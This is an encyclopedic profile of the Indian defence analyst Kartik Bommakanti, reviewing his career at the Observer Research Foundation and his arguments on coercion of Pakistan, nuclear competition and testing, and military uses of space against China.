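# Kartik Bommakanti: career and work on military technology, space and defence

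## Education, posts and place at the Observer Research Foundation

Kartik Bommakanti is a defence analyst and a Senior Fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He writes about military power in and around India, most often about what China's armed forces can do and how India should respond. ORF gives his speciality as the military side of space. It also lists emerging technologies and coercion, which means using threats or limited force to make an opponent refrain from, stop or undo an act. His work on coercion covers nuclear threats, conventional war and sub-conventional conflict, meaning insurgency and state-backed militancy that stay below open war between armies.

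China and Pakistan dominate Indian defence analysis because both have fought India, dispute territory with it and have nuclear weapons. India lost a border war to China in 1962 and has fought Pakistan four times since 1947. In *The Return of Nuclear Competition*, an article published by the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) on 25 May 2026, Bommakanti traced the two conflicts to "deep territorial, historical, and cultural animosities". Pakistan got most of the attention for decades. *Realignment and Indian Airpower Doctrine* describes a fixation on it that lasted until the end of the 1990s and left most Indian air bases near the Pakistani border. Planners now prepare for a "two-front war" against both countries at once. In *Today's Capabilities, Tomorrow's Conflicts*, an ORF brief, Das and Singh complained that forces built for such a large war had few options for small raids or evacuations.

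Bommakanti's essays often focus on China. The Observer Research Foundation lists 80 English pieces he wrote from about 2020 to early 2024 for Expert Speak, its series of short online essays. Twenty-five have China or the Chinese in the title. Two have Pakistan in the title, and one of those is about Pakistan's cooperation with China.

### ORF, its money and the government

ORF dates from 1990 and is funded by Reliance, one of India's richest industrial groups. *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?*, by the German broadcaster DW, described ORF as close to the country's foreign policy apparatus. ORF lists its donations by quarter in *Domestic contributions received between January to March 2025* and *Foreign contributions received between January to March 2026*, which also cover earlier quarters. The donations listed for the year to March 2025 add up to about Rs 370 million from domestic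 donors and Rs 185 million from foreign ones. Reliance Industries gave Rs 225 million, about 41 per cent of the total, as core funding and general grants, while the other domestic donors paid for projects. India's foreign ministry gave about Rs 15.5 million, under 3 per cent.

The government's influence at ORF comes more through shared events and people than through direct grants. Since 2016 ORF and the foreign ministry have jointly run the Raisina Dialogue, an annual conference on foreign policy, and DW reported that they share its cost. The Indian magazine The Caravan, in *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), credited the conference with raising ORF's prestige in India and abroad. S. Jaishankar became foreign minister in May 2019, and his son Dhruva joined ORF that September to direct its new American initiative, according to The Caravan's *Parent Entity*. Bommakanti wrote *Turbulence Ahead*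 (February 2026) with Dhruva Jaishankar and three others.

DW compared ORF's easy position with that of the Centre for Policy Research, a rival think tank whose foreign funding licence the government had suspended. Alok Bansal, a director of another institute with links to the governing party, replied that if ORF was a favourite, it had been "every government's favorite".

None of this settles how far the institution shapes what one of its analysts writes. Bommakanti does criticise official policy. One of his essays blames low spending on research for India's poor record in making its own arms, but this is weak evidence of independence, because donors who sell arms are unlikely to mind a call for more military spending. His commentary of March 2019 is stronger evidence. India had just shot down a satellite in a test that Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced himself, two weeks before voting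 began in a general election. The commentary appeared under the title "Modi's mission shakti could not have happened without Nehru's govt", which gave part of the credit to a prime minister from the rival Congress party.

Arms makers also give to ORF, in smaller amounts. Lockheed Martin's Indian company gave about Rs 8.9 million in the year to March 2025. General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, the American manufacturer of the MQ-9B drone, made three payments between December 2020 and December 2023, totalling about Rs 15.8 million. In October 2024 ORF published an essay by Bommakanti and his colleague Vivek Mishra on India's agreement to buy that drone. ORF's lists do not link donations to authors or papers, so the overlap is not evidence that donors influenced the essay, though it is a reason to know who they are.

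### Training and earlier posts

ORF's current profile of Bommakanti does not mention his education or where he worked before. Information on both comes from a single page, *Kartik Bommakanti is an Associate Fellow*, a blog's copy of an older ORF profile, posted on 17 March 2017. The original has not been found. *Kartik Bommakanti*, a page from the Takshashila Institution, another Indian institute, only repeats ORF's current text.

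According to the 2017 copy, he took an honours degree at Flinders University in Adelaide and an MRes, a research master's, in War Studies at King's College London. He also studied International Policy Studies at the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, then part of Middlebury College. His field there was nonproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The copy has lost letters from two of the degree names, giving the Flinders degree as "A. (Hons.)" and the Monterey degree as "A." They were probably a B.A. and an M.A.

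His earlier posts were all at institutes that study defence or security:

| Institute | Place | Post |
|---|---|---|
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | London | South Asia intern, Armed Conflict Database |
| Center for Defense Information | Washington | Research intern |
| Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses | New Delhi | Research assistant |
| Centre for Air Power Studies | New Delhi | Research associate |
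| S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies | Singapore | Senior analyst |

The two New Delhi institutes have since changed their names to the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, and the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (Kumar, 2026, *Jointness in India's Special Forces*).

None of these degrees or posts has a date. The table runs from intern to senior analyst, the reverse of the order in the 2017 copy, based on a guess from his job titles that he moved up in rank over time. The first firm dates in his career come from three journal articles. One, from 2009, is on space cooperation between India and the United States. The other two, from 2011 and 2012, are on the Kargil war and on the use of force among India, Pakistan and China. It is unclear where he worked when he wrote them, or what he did between the last article and March 2017, when he was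 already at ORF.

Bommakanti has also given no known account of why he chose this field. His work moved from nonproliferation to armed conflict, air power and finally space, which could reflect a plan or simply the openings that defence institutes offered.

### Titles at ORF

In March 2017 Bommakanti was an Associate Fellow in ORF's Strategic Studies Programme, which covers security and defence, and was working on a project about India's military space strategy towards China. Foreign Policy's undated author page for him also lists him as an Associate Fellow.

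He was a Senior Fellow by about the spring of 2024. An older copy of his Observer Research Foundation (ORF) profile gives him that title. The newest English commentary it lists is one that ORF posted on 19 April 2024, and it doesn't include his next, of 29 May. If ORF kept the list up to date, the copy dates from between those two dates, and he was promoted at some point in the previous seven years. He may well have held ORF's intermediate rank of Fellow, but no dated byline found so far confirms it.

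The description of his work changed slightly over the same years. "Asia-Pacific" became "Indo-Pacific", the term Indian and American officials now prefer, and his subjects came to include emerging technologies as well as space and coercion. His paper *A.I. in the Chinese Military* (2020) is part of this newer work on emerging technologies.

His article of May 2026 gives two affiliations. The closing line lists him as Senior Fellow for "Defence and National Security", while the author box beside it places him in the Strategic Studies Programme. The second is almost certainly right, because it matches both the staff directory of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) and ORF's author page for his 2026 pieces, *Kartik Bommakanti*. ORF's menu of programmes and centres has no entry called Defence and National Security, so the phrase probably describes his subject.

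### Where he publishes, and with whom

Bommakanti's writing falls into three groups, and they differ in how safely one can attribute the views in them to him.

His peer-reviewed work is the smallest group. ORF still lists only the three articles from 2009 to 2012, one in *Astropolitics* and two in *India Review*, and names no co-authors for them. The 2017 profile listed the three as "some of" his notable publications, so there may be others.

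The second group is his writing for ORF itself: Expert Speak essays, longer occasional papers and issue briefs, and an edited volume, *Indian Military Platform Modernisation* (2021), on the ships, aircraft and vehicles of the Indian forces. He wrote most of this alone. ORF translates much of it into Hindi, and its Hindi list of his work, Observer Research Foundation's *Kartik Bommakanti*, has 121 entries. Of the 80 most recent, which run from August 2022 to April 2025, only 12 name a co-author, a different one each time. The count is rough because ORF posted some pieces two or three times. The dates on the list are also poor evidence of when he made an argument, because ORF posted ten of the translations within three days in July 2023.

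The third group is newspaper commentary, which ORF reposts on its own site. Its list has 48 items from between May 2017 and November 2025. Bommakanti wrote 45 of them with Harsh V. Pant and three alone: one in May 2017, the satellite piece of March 2019, and one on Chinese spy balloons in February 2023.

Pant, Bommakanti's usual co-author, is far senior to him. The Observer Research Foundation page *Harsh V. Pant* lists him as Vice President for Studies and Foreign Policy at ORF and professor of international relations at King's College London. The King's College London page *Professor Harsh V Pant* lists him as head of the Strategic Studies Programme, which would make him the head of Bommakanti's department. Pant's name comes first on all 45 commentaries. Alphabetical order would put it second, so the order may reflect seniority or a larger share of the writing, but the list doesn't show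 which.

The author page for Kartik Bommakanti at Business Standard, an Indian business daily, shows six columns from December 2022 to February 2025 under his name alone. ORF reposted each column within two days, some under different headlines, and lists Pant as the first author of all six, which a newspaper reader could easily miss.

The joint commentaries are therefore evidence of what Bommakanti was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of what he would have argued alone. Where he has also written about the same subject by himself, the solo piece is the better source. For example, he and Pant published a commentary on the return of nuclear testing in November 2025, and six months later he took up the subject again in *The Return of Nuclear Competition*, which lists him as the only author.

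## Coercion and nuclear weapons

Bommakanti wrote about force and threats between India and its neighbours long before he wrote about nuclear testing. Both subjects depend on a few terms that people tend to use loosely in ordinary speech.

Coercion works only if the opponent concludes that giving way is the better choice. An essay in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn divides coercion into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to prevent an act the opponent has not yet taken. It can work by denial, convincing the opponent that an attack would fail, or by punishment, threatening unacceptable damage in return. Compellence aims to change what the opponent is already doing. *Priorities First*, an article in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, defines it as actively using military power to halt an action or make an adversary give up its preferred option. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence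 because a government that yields to it has to back down publicly.

Brute force does not need the opponent's consent. An army that drives the defenders off a hill has the hill, whatever their government decides. In a real war, brute force is harder to separate from coercion, since fighting for one hill also shows the enemy what losses it would suffer in holding the next.

### Kargil

The Kargil war of 1999 had elements of all three. A year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, India failed to deter Pakistani forces from seizing heights on its side of the Line of Control, the de facto boundary in Kashmir. India used brute force to retake them. *Conditional restraint*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes Indian soldiers scaling cliffs and fighting hand to hand for one peak after another. The United States also pressed Pakistan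 to withdraw, as Dagan Amos (2026) recounts, which was diplomatic compellence by a third party. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because Pakistan was losing the peaks at the same time as it came under American pressure.

India also held back. Its cabinet forbade ground and air forces to cross the Line of Control, although Indian troops had entered Pakistani territory in the wars of 1965 and 1971. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly argues that neither American intervention nor concern for India's image explains this restraint, and he takes it as a sign that nuclear deterrence is robust in South Asia. If he is right, Pakistan's nuclear weapons limited India even in a war that India won. *Conditional restraint* denies that Kargil was a case of nuclear deterrence. In *India's national security*, Pant and Bommakanti (2019) gave more weight to Indian politics, and saw Kargil as part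 of a long habit of restraint that they attributed to tight civilian control over the armed forces. They thought the nuclear tests had more effect on Pakistan, by helping to embolden it to attack.

Bommakanti's two *India Review* articles are "Coercion and Control" (2011), on Kargil, and "The Use of Force" (2012). Neither the full text nor an abstract of either article was found, so their titles and subjects are the only evidence of what he argued. The second article's subtitle begins "Stability and Instability", which recalls the familiar idea that nuclear weapons in South Asia make all-out war less likely and so make smaller attacks safer to attempt. The title does not show whether he accepted this idea. Later citations add little. Joshi and Endlaw (2024), in *India and Use of Force in International Politics*, cite the 2012 article only for a general remark that India's use of force matters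 more now that India has risen.

### Can India compel Pakistan?

The 2019 article Bommakanti wrote with Pant is his fullest available account of coercion. It appeared in the journal *International Affairs* but is missing from ORF's list of his journal articles. It is not a substitute for the 2011 article, because he wrote it eight years later and with a co-author.

Pant and Bommakanti called Kargil India's "sole tangible success since the nuclear tests of 1998". They contrasted it mainly with the crisis of 2001–02. After terrorists attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army to make Pakistan abandon its support for terrorism. This attempt at compellence produced nothing tangible. They attributed the failure to India's slow mobilisation and to its political leaders, who never clearly defined their objectives. India's strike corps, its main attacking formations,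 needed about three weeks to reach their staging areas, while Pakistan could mobilise in 96 hours, so India lost any chance of surprise.

Bratton (2010), in *Signals and Orchestration*, agreed about the objectives, finding that the government kept changing its demands. He added that civilians and soldiers coordinated poorly, and that India undercut its threats by asking the United States to press Pakistan at the same time. American pressure had accompanied an Indian advance at Kargil, but there was no such advance in 2002.

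The two crises explain much of the pessimism in the 2019 article. India could retake ground from Pakistani troops, but only Pakistan could end its sponsorship of militants, and India could not force it to. Pant and Bommakanti wrote that India's lack of retaliation for the 2008 terrorist attack on Mumbai confirmed to Pakistan that sponsoring terrorism worked. The Indian army's proposed answer was Cold Start, a plan to break the strike corps into smaller groups that could attack within days and seize a little territory before the crisis grew. Pant and Bommakanti saw its appeal but noted that civilian leaders had never fully embraced it. They also pointed to difficult terrain, ageing weapons and poor cooperation between the army, navy and air force, and concluded that India's ability to compel the Pakistani army was "relatively limited".

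India has since become more willing to use force. The 2019 article already covered the raids across the Line of Control in 2016 and the air strike on a militant camp at Balakot in February 2019, which it described as an attempt to call Pakistan's nuclear bluff. Joshi and Endlaw see a lasting shift under Modi and attribute it to a friendlier international setting, greater Indian capacity and the government's commitment. They also warn that each use of force raises public demand for another. Their evidence concerns India's willingness to strike, but compellence is a harder test because it also requires Pakistan to change its behaviour, so the 2019 article's conclusion could still be right.

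### The argument of 2026

In *The Return of Nuclear Competition*, published by the Observer Research Foundation in May 2026, Bommakanti turned from border crises to nuclear arsenals. He attributed the February 2026 lapse of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, to the growth of Chinese military power. He argued that China has abandoned its earlier restraint and wants to neutralise American nuclear superiority in both numbers and quality, while the United States has come to see arms control mainly as a constraint on itself. The United States and Russia still own about 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, but he argued that Washington does not regard Russia as a peer competitor.

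By Bommakanti's figures, China has carried out about 46 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States and over 700 by Russia, counting Soviet tests. China therefore has less data for designing new warheads, which gives it a strong incentive to test again. In October 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would resume testing after more than three decades. Bommakanti linked that decision to American alarm over a test that China allegedly carried out in 2020.

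He then discussed the weakening of nuclear arms limits and security guarantees. President Trump wants a treaty that includes China, but China considers its arsenal too small to restrict, and Russia wants Britain and France included. European governments doubt that the United States would still use its nuclear weapons to protect them, and Bommakanti thought Britain and France might build a joint deterrent with German help. He expected the American guarantee to Japan and South Korea to hold. He also worried that the pact Saudi Arabia and Pakistan concluded in September 2025 could push Iran towards a bomb and make Türkiye and Egypt reconsider their own positions.

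Competition with the United States leads China to build more weapons, which could compel India to expand its arsenal, and India's expansion would put pressure on Pakistan. India wants enough weapons to survive a Chinese first strike and retaliate, but many of the weapons it builds with China in mind could also hit Pakistan, so Pakistani planners cannot safely ignore them.

Others have reached the same conclusion. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, by Sukin and Mukherjee, introduces a collection in which the political scientist Debak Das describes "a cascade effect of reactionary vertical proliferation", meaning that countries with nuclear weapons build more in response to one another. He traces it from the United States and China to India and then Pakistan, and names AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, as another cause.

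The starting point of the chain is more open to dispute. Nicola Leveringhaus, another contributor to the collection, attributes China's build-up partly to domestic politics and partly to fear that American missile defences and non-nuclear precision weapons could leave China unable to retaliate. On that view, China is responding to American forces. Bommakanti's own position is not quite settled. In the body of the article he called China's growing capabilities "the most critical factor", but in the conclusion he gave the most decisive role to competition between China and the United States, which makes both countries responsible. In 2019 he and Pant had described China as expanding its arsenal "in response to increasing American and Russian capabilities", which is close to Leveringhaus's view.

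In their 2019 article, they also argued that India was under more pressure to deter Pakistan than to deter China, and that India and China had few reasons to threaten each other with nuclear weapons. In the 2026 article, Bommakanti wrote that the pressure on India comes from China. China's arsenal grew a good deal between the two articles, so he had reason to change his mind, but he did not discuss the earlier view. He also gave no figures for how India's or Pakistan's arsenal has changed in response so far. The South Asian end of the chain is a plausible forecast, and he wrote that it "could" happen.

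### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The United States says China secretly exploded a nuclear device in June 2020. A station in Kazakhstan recorded two seismic events close together, and Bommakanti gave the magnitude as 2.75, which is very small. The station belongs to the network that monitors compliance with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. A country can hide a test by "decoupling" it, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. A decoupled explosion can look like a minor earthquake or a mining blast.

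Bommakanti acknowledged that open sources offer no clear evidence of a test, but he included it in his total of 46 and suggested that China's small number of tests "may partly explain China's decision to test". Leaving it out would reduce the total to about 45, which hardly affects the comparison with the United States and Russia. His reasoning is a bigger problem. A shortage of past tests gives China a motive, but he used that motive to explain a decision that, by his own account, the public evidence does not clearly show China made.

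China called the accusation "completely groundless". In July, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in a state newspaper, defended the country's 30-year moratorium on testing. It restates the official position, so it is weak evidence. Rombach and Wirth's *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, written for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, treats the test as an unconfirmed accusation.

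On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear blasts, as The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the kind of hidden testing that the United States accuses China of. The experiment is not evidence about the alleged test of June 2020, but it suggests that American specialists still saw room to improve at recognising a muffled explosion, which is one more reason to leave that test out of the count.

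### What New START required

Bommakanti wrongly wrote that New START "required renewal every five years". The treaty ran for ten years from February 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia used that extension in 2021, so they had none left by 2026.

The error distorts Bommakanti's account of the treaty's end, which describes Washington as declining to renew, as if a routine renewal had been available. The real alternatives were a new agreement or an informal promise to keep to the old limits, and both needed Russia's cooperation. His larger point still holds, because the legal cap did disappear. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers, and did not cover warheads in storage. The lapse freed the United States and Russia to add warheads but did not change the legal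 position of China, which was never a party to the treaty.

### Should India test again?

In a November 2025 commentary, Pant and Bommakanti set out India's options without choosing one. The Observer Research Foundation lists the commentary as "US Nuclear Testing and India's Options", and ThePrint's *US to resume nuclear testing* appears to be the same piece under another headline.

India could break the moratorium on nuclear tests that it has kept since 1998. They argued that its civil nuclear agreement with the United States, the 123 Agreement, allows a test if the security environment changes. This overstates the clause they cite, which only commits the two governments to take such a change into account before ending cooperation. Their practical worry was that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control trade in nuclear goods, could punish a test by cutting off supplies to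 India's civilian reactors. India is not a member of the group. In a variant of this option, India would test, ask not to be sanctioned, and promise to sign the test ban treaty afterwards. They did not say why the suppliers would accept that bargain.

The other course was to build more weapons without testing. For this they pointed to a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fissile material than it consumes. ThePrint's text says India commissioned the reactor in 2026, but the commentary dates from November 2025, so this could only have been an expectation. They advised most firmly against delay because, although every option had serious drawbacks, putting off the decision could leave India with fewer options.

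In an older column for ORF, Manoj Joshi was much keener on testing. He thought an American test could be good news because India could then test too and confirm the design of its thermonuclear bomb, a far more powerful type of weapon. He believed India's 1998 tests had failed to do this, leaving a critical gap in its forces. The disagreement is about how much that gap matters. If India can deter China with simpler bombs, the risk that testing poses to its civilian reactors is hard to justify. But building more bombs of the existing designs will not give India a reliable thermonuclear weapon if it needs one.

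Gaurav Rajen had earlier described an intermediate option that Pant and Bommakanti left out. India could refine its designs through subcritical tests, which stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction and so avoid a nuclear explosion. He thought India would most likely choose this option in the near term. Such tests could not prove a thermonuclear design at full power.

Bommakanti's argument about China's incentive to test should apply even more strongly to India. The Arms Control Association's *The Risks of Further Nuclear Testing in South Asia* puts India and Pakistan at only five or six tests each, and raises the question of why both seemed content to stop there. Bommakanti did not compare India with China in this way in 2026. He expected India to respond with "further nuclear expansion", which is closer to building more weapons than to testing again.

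## Military uses of space

Armed forces use satellites to support troops on the ground by photographing enemy positions, carrying messages and giving soldiers and missiles their location. They also use anti-satellite weapons to deny an enemy this support, by striking a satellite with a missile, jamming its signals or breaking into its computers. Bommakanti's 2017 profile, *Kartik Bommakanti is an Associate Fellow*, lists his speciality as "the relationship between the space medium and terrestrial warfare". This covers both uses, which he has usually examined through the case of a war between India and China over their land border.

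### Satellites and warheads

Bommakanti's 2009 article in *Astropolitics* dealt with the fear among some American analysts that India would learn from civilian space cooperation with the United States how to put several nuclear warheads on one missile. Such warheads are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) because each can strike a different target. He had addressed the same fear a year earlier in *Are MIRVs and Satellite Integration and Dispensation Mutually Inclusive?* (2008), written for the Center for Defense Information, the Washington institute where he was once an intern. Judging by its title, the 2009 article seems to make the same argument, and the 2008 paper is the best available guide to it.

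The dispute was about India's first Moon probe, Chandrayaan-1, which was due to carry two NASA instruments. The analyst Jennifer Kline had reported a worry among missile experts in Washington that American engineers who helped to fit the instruments might pass on skills that people learn only by doing the work.

The final stage of a rocket that places several satellites in orbit releases one, restarts its engine, shifts to a slightly different path and releases the next. A missile with MIRVs carries a similar stage, called the "bus", which releases a warhead, backs away with small steering rockets and lines up for the next target. The American bus of the 1960s grew out of the Transtage, an upper stage for launching several satellites at once.

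After release, a satellite stays in orbit, where its operators can often correct a small error, but a warhead has to survive the heat of re-entry and land close to its target. Bommakanti listed five technologies that MIRVs need: restartable engines, small steering engines, precise inertial guidance, accurate re-entry vehicles and compact warheads. Launching satellites gives engineers practice with the engines and the guidance. They learn nothing from it about making a warhead small, and little about re-entry unless something returns to Earth. India had recovered a half-ton capsule from the sea in January 2007, after it spent 12 days in orbit.

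He concluded that the fear was misplaced. India had put three satellites in orbit from one rocket in 1999 and four payloads in January 2007, so it already knew how to release multiple payloads. Engineers would bolt the NASA instruments to the probe, so carrying them would not teach India how to release payloads. He credited India with "incipient capabilities" for MIRVs, well short of a finished system.

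This answers the charge about the Moon probe well, but it is less reassuring about civilian space programmes in general. To show that India did not need American help, he relies mostly on civilian achievements that a missile designer could also use, such as the restartable upper stage and the recovered capsule.

India's later record fits his view that releasing satellites is the easier part. After India launched 104 satellites on one rocket in February 2017, a South Asian Voices article described the launch as a sign of potential MIRV capability and cited Bommakanti on what else that capability required. India first tested MIRVs on 11 March 2024, on the Agni-5 missile (Sahgal 2024, *Mission Divyastra*). The test came 17 years after the four-payload launch, though political caution may explain part of the delay.

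### Weapons against satellites

In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, a capability India lacked. In *A Conceptual Analysis of Sino-Indian Space Deterrence and Space Warfighting*, Bommakanti (2017) considered how India should respond. He distinguished between space as a medium, through which satellites help armies fight on the ground, and space as a domain, where the fighting itself takes place. He expected fighting in space only as part of a land war, because India and China's dispute is over their border.

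Bommakanti rejected the idea of controlling space as a navy controls a sea, because no country can keep others out of orbit. He argued that India needed only enough capability to harm China's satellites if China attacked India's. That meant at least jamming, cyber attack and other methods that leave no debris, and at most a missile that could destroy a satellite. He also suggested aiming cruise missiles at Chinese ground stations, though India's cruise missiles lacked the range.

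According to Bommakanti, India's defence research agency planned to test an anti-satellite missile only in electronic simulations. He thought a weapon tested only this way would not deter anyone. He urged a real test against an old satellite about to fall out of orbit, so that the debris would clear within a few years. India carried out a fairly similar test on 27 March 2019, although the target was a satellite India had launched two months earlier. According to Scholz (2026) in *India's Space Policy*, the impact occurred at an altitude of 282 km and produced about 400 fragments of debris, compared with about 2,000 from the Chinese test at 865 km.

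A hit at 282 km does little to show whether India could reach the much higher orbits that many communications satellites use. In a later essay, which the Observer Research Foundation lists under the title "An A-SAT test ban can wait", Bommakanti calls for wider anti-satellite capabilities.

### The case for a network in orbit

Destroying Chinese satellites would not help Indian troops who lacked good satellites of their own. Bommakanti and Shimona Mohan discussed India's shortage of good satellites in the space section of *Emerging Technologies and India's Defence Preparedness* (2023), an ORF special report by Bommakanti, Joshi and colleagues.

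They complained that satellites work separately and depend on ground stations to route their data. A satellite that photographs Chinese troops may have to wait until it passes over a suitable station to send the picture down. They wanted India to build a space-ground integrated information network, which they compared to an "internet in the sky". Satellites in several orbits would pass data to one another and to users on the ground.

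Such a network has three parts: the satellites, the ground centres that manage them, and the terminals that soldiers, ships and aircraft carry. A few geostationary satellites, linked by lasers, form the backbone. Each stays about 36,000 km above one point on the equator and has more than a third of the Earth in view. A larger number of small satellites in low Earth orbit, at roughly 500 to 1,500 km, take pictures and exchange signals with users.

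Relay satellites connect the layers. A satellite in low orbit passes over a ground station in minutes, but a relay satellite in a higher orbit can keep it in view for much longer and pass on its data. China launched its first relay satellite in 2008. India's space agency, ISRO, was developing them for its planned crewed spaceflights. Bommakanti and Mohan found no plan for a military version and argued that soldiers needed relay satellites as much as astronauts did.

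### Delay and vulnerability

Low satellites relay messages faster than geostationary ones because the signal has less distance to cover. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second. A message sent through a geostationary satellite goes 36,000 km up and 36,000 km down, which takes 72,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 0.24 seconds. Through a satellite at 500 km, it travels only 1,000 km and takes about 0.003 seconds. In both cases, sending a question and receiving the answer takes twice as long.

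These are minimum figures, for a satellite directly overhead and equipment that adds no delay. In practice, the equipment can add more delay than the distance does. According to Bommakanti and Mohan, Iridium, a commercial network of low satellites, delivers voice and text in under two seconds. That limit is hundreds of times longer than the signal's travel time. A quarter-second delay is a nuisance in conversation and could matter to someone steering a drone, but it doesn't matter when sending a photograph of a supply dump.

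They also pointed out that light travels 31 per cent slower in fibre-optic cable than in space, so satellite links are faster over long routes. On shorter routes, the trip to orbit and back cancels the gain. With satellites at 500 km, a perfectly straight cable would be faster up to about 2,700 km, and New Delhi is only about 1,450 km from Tawang, a disputed district on the Chinese border. They also gave a better reason for using satellites there, which is that mountains get in the way of cables.

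Bommakanti and Mohan conceded that every orbit has weaknesses. They wanted several orbits so that an attack on one layer would leave another working.

| | Geostationary satellites | Small satellites in low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few, so the loss of one is serious | Many, and easier to replace |
| View | Wide and constant, but coarse | Narrower, with frequent passes |
| Equipment | Larger terminals on the ground | Light terminals, but weaker cameras and transmitters |
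| Missile attack | About five hours' warning | Hard to destroy them all |
| Cyber attack | Fewer points of entry | Many points of entry |

China's DN-2 missile would need five hours to climb to geostationary orbit. A satellite could move out of the way in that time, but moving burns fuel and shortens its working life. India would also have to notice the launch and work out which satellite was the target. In 2017 Bommakanti thought it extremely difficult for any satellite to dodge a missile, because satellites carry so little fuel. The more hopeful view of 2023 is reasonable for high orbits, but a missile can reach a low orbit in minutes.

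Encryption would make the small satellites harder to hack, but it would also have drawbacks. The authors thought India might need it anyway for nuclear command and control, the links through which leaders would order a nuclear strike, even if ordinary missions did not require it.

Bommakanti and Mohan's claim that geostationary satellites are safer from hackers holds only for the older type, which repeats the signals it receives. The backbone they proposed would sort and route data in orbit, and the extra software would give hackers more to attack. Using several orbits therefore protects better against missiles than against hackers, who might use the links between layers to move from one to another.

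### Two unfinished models

Bommakanti and Mohan offered India two templates for a satellite network. One was the American Transformational Satellite programme (TSAT), which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009 before launching any satellites. The other was China's planned network, which they expected to have six geostationary satellites, 120 in low orbit and possibly some in between.

TSAT is useful as a list of what a military network should do. Its design had at least five geostationary satellites with laser links between them, routing in orbit, very high data rates and protection against jamming. But it is a poor guide to what India could afford, since the United States had far more money to spend and still gave up on it. The paper acknowledges that readers might find the design dated and calls the programme "defunct", but does not discuss why it ended. Its diagram of TSAT comes from a 2007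 American paper whose subtitle begins "Falling Short on Delivering Advanced Capabilities".

TSAT's layout also fits badly with Bommakanti and Mohan's case for several orbits, because the backbone they described was entirely geostationary. Khan and Kumar report in *A Dark Matter* (2026) that the United States has since moved towards large numbers of small satellites, partly so that the network can survive an attack. Bommakanti and Mohan reported that GuoWang, a planned constellation of 13,000 satellites, had superseded two smaller Chinese projects, yet they used those two projects to gauge the size of India's low-orbit layer. They did not estimate the layer's cost.

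### China's Strategic Support Force

The Observer Research Foundation published Bommakanti's next long paper on the subject, *Beyond Cyber Fires and Ukraine*, on 1 September 2023. It examined the Chinese organisation that would attack India's satellites, the Strategic Support Force. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had created the force in 2015 to combine space, cyber and electronic warfare. Bommakanti expected China to seek a short war for limited territory and to start jamming NavIC, India's satellite navigation system, early on. China could also feed NavIC false data, so that Indian missiles would miss and their crews would not know why. He recommended that India set up a similar unified service.

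China disbanded the force on 19 April 2024, less than eight months later. According to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), three separate arms for space, cyber and information networks replaced it, all under the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. Bommakanti described the network arm, the Information Support Force, as the old force's replacement. Mulvaney, in *The PLA's New Information Support Force*, treated it as a part split off from the old force, which fits the three-way division better.

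In an ORF article of May 2024, Bommakanti offered three explanations for China's decision to dissolve its Strategic Support Force. The Central Military Commission may have wanted closer control. The PLA's regional theatre commands had needed the force's approval to use its resources, and the force could delay or refuse. The war in Ukraine had also shown the value of getting such support quickly. He warned that the command facing India could now call on space and cyber units more easily. Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, reposted the article in *China y la Fuerza de Apoyo a la Información*.

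His explanation undercuts his advice from the previous year, because if a unified service was too rigid for China, India has reason to hesitate before copying it. He did not revisit the recommendation, but he left open the possibility that China would revive the force in another form.

### India's position in 2026

India still has far fewer satellites than China. Khan and Kumar report 57 Indian satellites in operation in December 2025 and more than 1,015 Chinese satellites in orbit in October 2024. The Chinese military can use over 510 satellites with cameras, radar or other sensors. The two countries' totals include both civilian and military satellites, so they are only a rough measure of what either military could use in a war.

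Navigation is a particular weakness for India. It decided to build NavIC after the Kargil war, when Scholz thinks the United States probably denied it the most accurate GPS signals. By July 2025 India had launched 11 NavIC satellites, but only four were still providing positions. A receiver normally needs four for a full fix, so India had no spare, and China would have to disable only a few to carry out the attack that Bommakanti feared.

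India still relies on American satellites to watch its borders. An October 2020 agreement gives it access to American geospatial data. Bommakanti credited American surveillance with enabling India to defeat a Chinese incursion at Yangtse, near Tawang, in December 2022. During the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, ISRO supplied most of the images, but India also turned to the American company Maxar. In 2023 Bommakanti doubted that the West would help India in a war as it had helped Ukraine, so by his own reasoning this reliance is a serious risk.

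The government's main remedy is SBS-3, a programme to put 52 surveillance satellites in orbit by 2029. It approved the plan in late 2024 at a cost of about Rs 270 billion, and private companies are to build 31 of the satellites. Existing satellites can take several days to pass over the same stretch of border again, while real-time awareness would require a pass every hour or two. More satellites will help, but they will not by themselves form the network that Bommakanti and Mohan wanted. C V S Kiran, a former ISRO engineer, told Khan and Kumar that the real challenge was deciding who commands the satellites, who combines their data and how it reaches the forces.

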